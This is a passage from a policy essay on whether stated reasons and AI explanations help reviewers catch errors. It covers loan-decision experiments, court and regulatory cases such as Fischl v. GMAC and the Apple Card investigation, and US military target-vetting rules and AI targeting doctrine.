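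The same split appears in medicine. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. If an AI seldom errs, explanations can therefore raise average accuracy while making its few errors harder to catch.

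Explanations written by language models seem to have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03), but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. The most persuasive explanations had less influence, perhaps because readers found them overdone. A study of people screening innovations, reported in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that narrative explanations can suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects flawed advice.

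The 2023 survey *In Search of Verifiability* covers experiments across many such tasks and concludes that explanations rarely produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In one group of studies, people given explanations did better than people working alone or with recommendations alone, but worse than the AI. Explanations also made people more confident and made the AI seem more useful, without necessarily improving their decisions. According to the survey, an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. Someone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it to the exit, but a loan officer can't check a forecast of default when deciding on a loan, because the borrower won't default or finish repaying for months or years.

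On this evidence, lending is fairly typical, and if anything the lists of factors did less harm there than elsewhere, possibly because the lists in the lending tests contained so little information. In Lai and Tan's (2019) earlier experiment on detecting deception, as Cau and Spano describe it, telling people that the machine was highly accurate could improve their performance about as much as showing them the factors. Some of the gains credited to explanations may therefore come from people trusting a good model more.

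### Professionals whose job is to review loans

Experienced loan officers might use reasons better than the public does, since they know what usually makes a loan go bad. *The Power of Disagreement* tested this in a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four combinations.

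In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said that evaluators who saw the rationale did not override the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases to override. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the whole gain came from a fairly small number of corrections. Most of these approved good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

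The evaluators found the errors by noticing when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, such as (to invent an example) a "high risk" label on an applicant whose listed factors were nearly all favourable. They tended to be right when they disagreed with the algorithm for this reason. General differences in how people and the algorithm judged applications led to more disagreement but not to better decisions.

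This is the best evidence that professionals can use a list of factors to find errors, but it also suggests that they will miss errors that don't produce contradictions. If a model counts the same fact twice, the reasons it gives will agree with each other. Two intelligence reports with a common origin will also agree, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions would find none in either case.

A second field experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested when human review improves on a machine's decisions at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing when they had only a large volume of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine's decisions alone and narrowed gaps between men and women. Having both seems to have led them to rethink the case and connect facts the machine had missed.

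Lu worked on both experiments, so the results are less independent than if separate teams had produced them. But they are consistent in that reasons helped people with professional experience who were reviewing real applications, though in the second experiment they helped only when reviewers also had a thick file.

The main experiment with professionals in a more controlled setting suggests that showing them less information can improve their decisions. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors decided on simplified versions of real applications and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and others learned only whether it was above a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with the yes-or-no version than with the full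 estimate, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They were also about 7% faster than with the full estimate.

Less information can help because people don't give an estimate the weight it deserves. Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 55%, which by itself favours approval under the experiment's rules, but a cautious officer refuses. If the officer hears only "above 50%", that case looks the same as one at 95%, and the officer is more likely to approve. This gets people to follow the AI more closely, which was the right aim here because the AI's estimate already reflected everything useful in the applications. For an officer with other information, the yes-or-no version would have a drawback, because it hides which cases are close. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test reasons, so their result doesn't show whether a contribution breakdown would have helped or hurt. It is still evidence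 against assuming that professionals always decide better with more detail.

### What the reader can check the reasons against

Reasons may help mainly when the reader knows something else about the case, which would make the favourable and unfavourable results easier to reconcile. A second experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) shows how this works. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants evaluated a loan that an AI had labelled "high risk", perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the employment gap was behind the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

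This news made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants now had good reason to distrust the label, and if something else had, the certificate hardly mattered. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters walked them through this logic, so people can apparently have both pieces of information needed for a correction without seeing that they are connected.

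Loan officers often know things that a model doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the records of a small-business lender where officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more to loan profits when decisions used more "soft" information, meaning impressions and context that don't fit easily into a database, and less when their own interests diverged from the company's. These patterns in company records indicate where human review is more useful, but they don't isolate the effect of showing reasons.

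A list of factors might also tell officers where to look for soft information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at processing "hard" information such as figures. Officers attended to only a few striking signals, such as a large jump in cash flow, but they used these to decide where to ask more questions. Reason codes could plausibly serve the same purpose if the officer has time to call the applicant. An experiment that doesn't let participants ask questions can't measure this benefit.

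None of this rules out the view that reasons mainly increase acceptance. The field experiments differ from the online ones in several ways, including the participants' experience, the stakes and the amount of information, so outside knowledge may not explain the different results. Explanations also misled medical students, despite their having some expertise. But the sceptical results come mostly from tests in which people had little means of checking the reasons they were given. Green and Chen's participants had only the model's inputs and could not ask for more. Someone who checks a target nomination using only its per-source evidence summary would be in much the same position.

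### People who would rather not look

Reasons can help only reviewers who look at them, and many participants in Chan's main experiment chose not to. They acted as loan officers choosing between two unemployed people who each wanted $10,000. According to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan recruited 2,512 people online. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations when they had the option.

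Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the scores and more likely to skip the explanations. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip them. The gap nearly disappeared when the explanations contained no information about race or sex. Chan interprets this as people avoiding information that might oblige them to give up a profitable choice.

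Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to shift towards an equal allocation when the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. It gives the relative increase as 40.6%, which implies a starting rate of about 18%. These overrides went against the AI's profit-maximising advice, so judging them by repayment would tend to count them as wrong. A lender might well want its officers to make them anyway, since basing the decision on race or sex would be illegal.

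### Little evidence on reason codes as lenders print them

There is little direct evidence on whether printed reason codes help loan officers. None of these experiments gave officers about four standard phrases, with no amounts and sometimes no direction, and compared their decisions with those of officers who saw only the score. The list that Green and Chen showed to lay people is the closest in form. The field experiments had the right readers, but they tested whether an algorithm's rationale was useful, not how a notice was worded.

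Asking professionals to rate an explanation is easier than testing whether it helps them catch errors, but much less informative. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a small language model to explain mortgage decisions separately to officers and applicants. Loan professionals rated its explanations higher than the untrained model's for relevance to risk and fit with the decision. Those ratings don't establish that the professionals would have caught more of the trained model's errors.

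Letting staff override an AI need not make decisions worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which giving a human banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. The experiment compared advice with and without a banker, so it doesn't show whether giving bankers reasons makes a difference. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, was due to run from September 2025 to September 2026. It gives an AI assistant to bank loan officers whose staff number is odd, then tracks approval rates and how the approved loans perform. Because it varies access to the whole assistant, it can't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

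## What courts and bank supervisors learned from stated reasons

Loan officers need an explanation before they decide, but regulators and courts usually review a case afterwards and can legally demand the lender's files. An adverse action notice gives them a written claim to check. Courts have penalised vague notices, and examiners have relied on the duty to give reasons when making lenders test how they choose them. But investigators who wanted to know whether a lender treated people fairly learned mostly from its data and models, and little from the stated reasons.

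### From a stated reason to a sanction

Enforcement takes four steps. The lender first states a reason for the denial, then keeps the application and the information it used. An examiner from a regulator, or an applicant who sues and obtains the file, compares the stated reason with those records. Finally, the regulator or court orders the lender to change its practice or pay. If any step fails, the reason has no effect on the lender.

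Here are four invented refusals and what an outsider could learn from each:

| Reason on the notice | What the lender's file contains | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Insufficient income" | Income well above the lender's minimum | The reason is false |
| "Credit references" | A two-year credit history and no earlier car loan | The reason is vague, because the lender had a more specific one |
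| "Length of employment" | 14 months in the job, while a similar applicant with 14 months got the loan | The lender may have applied its standard inconsistently |
| "Length of residence" | Eight months at the address, which the model scored low | No fault |

The fourth lender could still be doing something wrong. Suppose short residence is much more common in one ethnic group and doesn't help predict default once the model accounts for income. The notice would still match the file exactly, because it accurately reports the factors a bad model used. An examiner would need results for thousands of applicants, and some way to test the model without that factor, to discover the problem.

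Models also make the comparison harder because the examiner has to recalculate the reasons instead of reading a loan officer's notes. That takes the same version of the model, the same grouping of inputs and the same reference group, none of which Regulation B's record-keeping rule mentions. An examiner who gets a different list from the lender's may have found an error, or may only have compared the applicant with different people.

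Models make checking easier in one respect. If loan officers give a false reason in 2% of refusals, an examiner who reads 50 files has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Faulty software tends to repeat its mistake for every applicant in the same position, so an examiner who finds the mistake in one file can infer that it probably affects all of those applicants.

### A car buyer with "insufficient" references

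An applicant can win a case over a vague reason for a credit denial without proving discrimination. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for an applicant on this ground, even though the lender's letter closely followed the government's sample wording.

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, who was 27 and earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs, asked to borrow $12,000 toward a $15,000 BMW. General Motors' lending company, GMAC, got a credit bureau report on him, and its credit supervisor decided that his credit history was too short and thin and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. He was paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, but GMAC's system did not count real estate payments.

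GMAC's form letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". In the section for disclosing outside information, GMAC had marked "disclosure inapplicable". Yet it had relied on the credit bureau's report, which wrongly listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past job and a Sears account in good standing as a credit inquiry.

Fischl found out because he was persistent. He got his credit report the same day and saw GMAC's inquiry on it. Then he telephoned GMAC, whose staff gave him more specific reasons and the name of the bureau. Shortly afterwards he borrowed $12,000 from a local bank at a lower interest rate.

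The trial judge ruled for GMAC because its phrase resembled one on the Federal Reserve Board's sample form, and the law protected lenders who used the form. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It thought the Board's phrase, "insufficient credit references", suggested too few references, while GMAC's version suggested that something was wrong with the ones Fischl had. That distinction is rather thin. The court's better argument was that even if the two phrases meant the same thing, Fischl couldn't know what would have been sufficient. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that "many things" could come under the phrase. Fischl therefore had no way to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. The court also found that the telephone explanations did not make up for the letter.

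The appeals court also rejected GMAC's defence under the FCRA. The trial judge had reasoned that GMAC refused Fischl for what was missing from his credit report, since nothing in it was adverse. The appeals court held that a lender must disclose that it used the report whenever the contents contributed to the refusal, even if every entry is favourable. This matters for people with short credit histories, whose reports may contain nothing bad.

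The court also quoted a new Federal Reserve Board interpretation that warned lenders against just ticking the closest box on the sample form. The CFPB repeated this rule forty years later in its now-withdrawn 2023 circular.

The ruling against a vague reason in Fischl's case is encouraging, but it took a determined applicant and a trial to find out what GMAC had considered. GMAC's policy of ignoring mortgages when judging whether somebody can sustain monthly payments also seems strange, but the court had no reason to rule on it. If the letter had given "no comparable monthly payments, excluding mortgages" as the reason, it would probably have been lawful, and Fischl would at least have known what to dispute.

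The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider damages, which could cover humiliation as well as lost money. The Justice Department had also acted against vague reasons, obtaining a 1979 consent judgment that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from citing "insufficient credit references" without explaining how they were insufficient.

### What New York could reconstruct about the Apple Card

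The Apple Card investigation involved the opposite situation, in which the lender had good records but gave customers poor explanations. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019, and Goldman made the credit decisions. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

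*Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the New York State Department of Financial Services' investigation into whether the bank had discriminated against women. The department's analysts ran regressions on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department also found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no evidence that the bank intentionally judged them by a different standard.

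The department asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. In every case the bank identified factors such as credit score, income, debt, utilization and missed payments. The decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy, and none of the factors was unlawful. Many of the couples shared bank accounts and assumed that this entitled them to the same terms, but their credit files differed. For instance, one spouse might be named on the mortgage and have several credit cards, while the other had a single card.

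So the bank could give investigators reasons that its staff hadn't given customers. The duty to give reasons was little help to those customers, because the New York State Department of Financial Services understood it to cover refusals of credit, not the terms of credit granted. The ECOA also treats refusing roughly the amount an applicant requested as adverse action, but credit card applicants seldom request a particular limit. The entrepreneur's wife could therefore receive a twentieth of her husband's limit and have no right to know why.

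The investigation's regressions are much stronger evidence than Goldman's explanations. Goldman produced the explanations after people complained, and a bank with dozens of facts about each customer can nearly always find some that fit its decision. The regressions covered people who hadn't complained and didn't depend on the bank's account of itself. But they compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, so they couldn't establish whether those characteristics were fair.

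The department acknowledges this limit and gives the example of payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive. Payday lenders usually don't report loans that borrowers repay, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports. If someone repays nine payday loans and defaults on the tenth, their file may contain only the default, and a lender could cite it in an accurate denial notice.

The investigation did lead to better explanations. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman began inviting some refused applicants to join a programme called Path to Apple Card. It gives them steps to follow, such as reducing card debt or paying off overdue balances, and applicants who complete them satisfactorily are approved. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Almost a third of participants were on track for approval within weeks.

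This solves a problem that ordinary reason codes don't, because the lender commits to honouring its own advice. But the department had no comparison group, so we can't tell from its figures how many of these people would have qualified without the programme.

### What federal examiners found inside the models

New York checked the results of a lender's decisions. Federal examiners later checked how lenders chose the reasons they gave for denying credit. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that some car lenders used machine-learning models with more than a thousand inputs, many of them not traditional in credit scoring. These lenders had not done enough to ensure that they selected reasons lawfully, and they had never validated that their methods produced accurate reasons.

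In that finding, the CFPB didn't report that any particular reason was false. It also kept the lenders anonymous and used the plural even where a finding might concern only one, so nobody can tell how common the problem was. Still, a lender that hasn't tested its method doesn't know whether its notices are true.

The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders rewrote their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) called the document the CFPB's clearest directives so far on such methods. But the agency didn't specify what validation had to include, so lenders could choose among faithfulness tests that can give conflicting results.

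The document's most serious findings came from a different kind of test. Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants at credit card lenders had disproportionately worse results than white applicants, both in whether they got a card and in what it cost, and that certain scoring models contributed to the gaps. They then used open-source software to build alternative models, keeping the lender's type of algorithm and its credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that seemed to reduce the gaps meaningfully and predicted about as well.

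No collection of reason codes could have produced that result. A lender could give faithful reasons for every refusal under either of two equally accurate models, even if one refused twice as many Black applicants as the other. If the lender used that model, an examiner could learn of the fairer option only by building or finding it.

The car lenders' choice of inputs had similar problems. They kept any input that their analysis suggested improved accuracy at all, without measuring by how much, even when it might predict an applicant's race or another protected characteristic. The CFPB directed them to review inputs before using them and to look for less discriminatory models. The agency removed the effects test from Regulation B in 2026, so federal examiners now have much less legal basis for telling lenders to look for less discriminatory models.

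### Reasons in mortgage data

Researchers outside government can't demand a lender's files, but for mortgages they have a partial substitute. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires many lenders to report data on their applications, which now include each applicant's race and income and the lender's decision. For refusals, lenders report up to four reasons from a standard list:

- debt-to-income ratio
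- employment history
- credit history
- collateral
- insufficient cash
- unverifiable information
- an incomplete application
- denial of mortgage insurance
- other

If a lender says it refused people for their debt-to-income ratios, a researcher can use the data to compare their reported ratios with those of people it approved. A researcher can also check whether a lender cites "incomplete application" more often when it refuses members of one ethnic group, which might mean that its staff give that group less help with paperwork.

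The categories are too broad for much more. "Credit history" covers a bankruptcy, a single late payment and a file as thin as Fischl's. Lenders that choose "other" must describe the reason in their own words, but the CFPB leaves those descriptions out of the public data, along with credit scores. If a bank cites credit history for 40% of the Black applicants it refuses and 25% of the white ones, the Black applicants may have had worse records, or staff may have judged similar records more harshly. Staff may also have had several true reasons to choose from and chosen differently for the two groups.

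Stated reasons can fail to reveal discrimination because lenders report them only for applicants they refuse. If a bank overlooks a late payment for white applicants but refuses Black applicants for the same thing, every reason it states is true. The unequal treatment shows only when the refusals are compared with the approvals, which have no stated reasons.

Economists have therefore needed fuller files. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked lenders for 38 additional pieces of information on mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. Their results, published in 1996, showed that lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. The gap of 18 percentage points shrank to about 8 after the economists accounted for credit history, debts and other differences. They suspected that lenders were more willing to overlook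 flaws in white applicants' files.

Critics disputed the quality of the Boston data, and later work with better information found a smaller unexplained gap. Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential mortgage data that included credit scores and automated underwriting recommendations. They found remaining gaps of only 1 to 2 points, at least partly due to risk factors they couldn't observe directly. Lending may also have become fairer between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't settle how much the additional information mattered, but neither result could have come from a tally of stated reasons.

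### What a European court requires

European law treats the right to an explanation differently. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company's automated assessment was unfavourable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer asked for this information, and the dispute was over how much the company had to reveal.

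The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that the company might meet this requirement by telling the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

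An American lender can give "length of residence" as a reason for denial without explaining further. Under the European standard, a company would probably have to explain how the customer's eight months at an address affected the assessment, and perhaps that three years would have changed it. But the American lender has to give its reasons, or at least mention the right to them, without being asked. In the Austrian case, the customer had to request an explanation and then take legal action to get it.

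The court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which has the weaknesses that Barocas and colleagues identified. The judgment sets out what people are entitled to receive, but testing is needed to find out whether they would understand it better than a list of reason codes.

Its treatment of secrecy is more useful to outside supervisors. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The authority or court can therefore check the full calculation even if the customer sees only part of it. Armed forces could use a similar arrangement, since they could show their intelligence sources to an inspector with a security clearance, though they would never show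 them to a target.

### Fewer checks in late 2026

American supervisors have continued to warn about AI in lending while several agencies have cut back on checking it. On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech in Milan about AI and the financial system. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he said that developers struggle to make their models "explainable, and replicable" and called for action to reduce the risk that AI "reinforces biases in consumer lending".

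Lending was a small part of a speech mostly about markets, cyberattacks and bank runs. Two days later, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) discussed what the warning meant for refused borrowers. Records of rent and employment can act as proxies that lead to unfair lending. A borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got the record. If a rental history came in a consumer report, the lender must name the supplier, which GMAC failed to do in its letter to Fischl.

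Barr's concern is not Federal Reserve policy. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technology.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). If that is right, an examiner could follow the framework and conclude that a bank manages its model well without ever comparing a denial notice with the applicant's file.

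The OCC could reply that the CFPB is mainly responsible for supervising the largest banks under the ECOA. That answer is weaker now that the CFPB has cut back its own work, and each agency could leave the job to the other.

*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that the OCC and the Fed were questioning banks closely about AI. But examiners now have less power to act on the answers. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, adopted new standards for criticising them. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, these standards focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation.

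The 2025 finding about car lenders concerned only process, since the lenders had failed to validate a method. Wrong reason codes are also unlikely to threaten a bank's finances. An examiner who found the same failure at a bank today might therefore have trouble raising it formally, depending on how the agencies apply the standards to consumer protection. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the limits on examiners, though mainly because of other AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

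There are also fewer examiners. The Fed planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff by 30% by the end of 2026, according to MNI's *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr*. Barr argued that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act in time.

The CFPB has decided to stop publishing complaint narratives, which are customers' own accounts of what went wrong. The Apple Card case is a good argument for continuing to publish them. That investigation began with public complaints, in which other customers recognised their own experience. Readers couldn't tell from a table of complaint counts by category that twenty people had received the same implausible reason from one lender.

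### What the duty achieves without much supervision

Some of the benefits Congress wanted don't directly require an examiner, such as letting applicants dispute errors and learn where their credit is weak. But these benefits depend on accurate reasons, which cost money to produce.

Suppose a lender that cares only about cost would spend $300,000 a year to validate its method and pay $2 million if an examiner caught it using an unvalidated one. Validation is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught each year is above 15%. If a regulator cuts that chance from 20% to 10%, validation is no longer worthwhile, even though the law and the penalty are the same and applicants still receive notices that look no different from before.

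Lenders have other reasons to be careful, including state regulators. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of fourteen states including New York and California, says that claims based on discriminatory effects remain enforceable under those states' civil rights laws. The Apple Card investigation shows that a state can analyse hundreds of thousands of decisions if it has the staff. An applicant's protection therefore depends increasingly on where they live.

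Applicants also have five years to sue under the ECOA, but lenders generally have to keep a consumer's file for only 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision, unless they learn that they are under investigation or the applicant sues. A lender that refuses someone in November 2026 may therefore destroy the file in December 2028. The applicant would have almost three years left to sue, but the only remaining evidence might be the denial notice.

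## What is known about how target nominations are checked

Outsiders almost never see the file behind a military attack, whereas a refused credit applicant who sues can obtain the lender's file. Most of what is known about how reviewers check nominations therefore comes from written rules and from press reports with anonymous sources. The public American rules require staff to list the sources behind most planned targets, but not to say how much each source counted in a software score. The press reports suggest that some reviewers had too little time to read the evidence they already had, or were not told to read it, which would limit how much a better summary could help them.

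### What an American target folder has to contain

The most detailed public rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported their disclosure that November. The rules bind the Defense Department and the military services but not the CIA (Popular Science, *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*). The Joint Chiefs may have revised them since. The public doctrine on joint targeting (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) follows them.

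Staff who propose a target build an electronic folder for it. Before the intelligence agencies review the folder, staff must describe the target, explain what it does for the enemy, predict what an attack would achieve and document the sources. If the target is a person, the Joint Chiefs prefer a photo but don't require one. If staff have neither a photo nor a physical description, they need enough other information, such as the person's phones or daily movements, to distinguish the person from everyone else.

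The Joint Chiefs want the record to hold all the intelligence used, so that the agencies can review it thoroughly. Most finished intelligence reports are in databases that the agencies can search, so the folder only has to cite them. Staff must add to the folder itself anything that can't go into the main targeting database, such as drone video or low-level tactical reports.

The source entry in the standards' sample folders lists only a report's serial number, issuer and date. A reviewer can use these to look up the report, but can't tell from the entry what the report says or which claim about the target it supports.

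Analysts must also choose a confidence level for each statement in the database. If they forget, the system records "Truth Cannot Be Judged". This default is sensible because a reviewer will treat the unrated statement as doubtful.

For sourcing, the standards refer staff to a rule for the intelligence agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts must add a numbered citation wherever a judgement depends on a source and describe whatever affects the source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, its possible bias or the age of its information. The rule "strongly" encourages them to add a short statement about the sources as a whole, and the Office's *ICD 203*, which sets general standards for analysis, repeats the advice.

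Here is how these rules compare with a per-source evidence summary:

| What a reviewer might want to know | Status in the sourcing rule |
|---|---|
| Who produced each report, when, and where to find it | Required |
| What affects each source's credibility | Required |
| Which sources matter most to the main judgements | Strongly encouraged |
| Which sources corroborate or contradict each other | Strongly encouraged |
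| How much each source added to a software score | Not covered |

American analysts already have a model for most of what a per-source summary would contain, but under it they write the text themselves and describe each source's importance in words. If software merges the reports and calculates a score, a source can have a large effect that no analyst intended or noticed, and the rule doesn't address this.

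The rule does help when reports share an origin, because analysts should cite the most original report that contains the information. In the weapons-store example, an analyst who knew that the caller was repeating the informant should cite the informant. The optional statement also covers which sources are "meaningfully corroborative", and two reports of one observation do not corroborate each other. But analysts can report a common origin only if they know about it.

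A technical specification from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out how to record citations as data, partly so that agencies can see how often analysts use the intelligence they collect. Listing the sources behind a nomination therefore shouldn't require much new technology. Working out how much each source counted is harder, and it involves the same choices about grouping and comparison that lenders face.

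The sourcing rule also has an exception for emergencies. If analysts can't include the sources in time, for instance during a fast-moving military operation, they can issue the report without them and reissue it with sources within 30 days. The exception covers analytic reports, but if a command also applied it to target folders, a reviewer could approve an attack weeks before the list of sources arrived.

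### How the agencies vote

The command that proposes a target first checks that the folder is complete. It then asks the intelligence agencies whether the evidence supports the description of the target, a step the military calls vetting. Four agencies normally take part: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery.

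The reviewing agencies get about 20 targets at a time and have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. They check nine items, including the sourcing. Each agency then agrees, agrees with comments, disagrees and explains why, or abstains because it has no relevant expertise or intelligence. If an agency doesn't answer, the command can't record this as an abstention and must tell the officer who approves the target.

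In one of the sample folders, the invented target is a communications station that serves both civilians and an enemy's air defences. The CIA and DIA agree with the description, and the NSA abstains. The NGA agrees but points out that a place marked "Unidentified Area" on the target graphic is a recreation area, and that the folder should list it among the things an attack might harm.

The NGA could correct the folder because it knew things about the place that the folder didn't include. This fits the evidence from lending, where professional reviewers improved on a machine's decisions when they had plenty of information besides its explanation. A per-source summary would identify the images the software had used, but it wouldn't supply the agency's own knowledge of the place.

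The voting is less suited to finding out whether reports share an origin, because each agency judges accuracy only within its own field. For the suspected weapons store, the NSA could confirm that the call took place and the CIA could confirm that its informant named the house. Both would be right to agree, and the commander would see two agencies supporting the nomination even though only one person had made the original claim. An agency that noticed this could say so in a comment, but a shared origin isn't one of the nine items.

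After the agencies vote, a senior officer with a legal adviser decides whether the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims, which the agencies don't vote on. This officer judges the attack as a whole, and probably relies heavily on the agencies' votes to decide whether the target is what the folder claims.

Many attacks don't go through this whole process. The agencies don't have to vet enemy units, troops and equipment whose military role is obvious. Commanders can skip vetting for other targets too, though the Joint Chiefs warn that this may significantly increase the risk. In a crisis, forces may also attack targets that nobody has developed to these standards.

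A later investigator may have trouble reconstructing what reviewers saw. Agencies record their votes in the targeting database, but the Joint Chiefs describe it as "not a historical archive". Once a plan's target lists are approved, staff are supposed to immediately delete earlier versions or store them offline. The intelligence agencies' rule requires analysts to keep short-lived sources, such as chat messages, for at least a year, about half as long as lenders must keep a refused consumer's application.

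### Newer rules and proposals

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The article relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, and the Pentagon has not published the new version.

Accounts of the new doctrine differ. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes it as already moving commanders from starting attacks to supervising attacks that AI starts. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that was also relaying Western reports, describes a more limited change. In that account, the doctrine includes a possible future move to systems in which AI starts actions under human control, but humans start them under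 present rules. The second account seems more plausible because it separates the current rule from the prediction. Neither account establishes whether the doctrine changes what a reviewer sees.

The main US policy on AI in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies what the person must know, so a commander could claim to meet any of them after reading a full folder or glancing at a score.

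It is also unclear how far such policies apply to software that only proposes targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law of armed conflict holds commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they can use AI in the steps leading to an attack.

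On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and to update the 2023 directive within 90 days. Small Wars Journal reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill that would write the directive into law. Both measures mainly concern how much control humans keep over weapons and would affect target nominations only indirectly.

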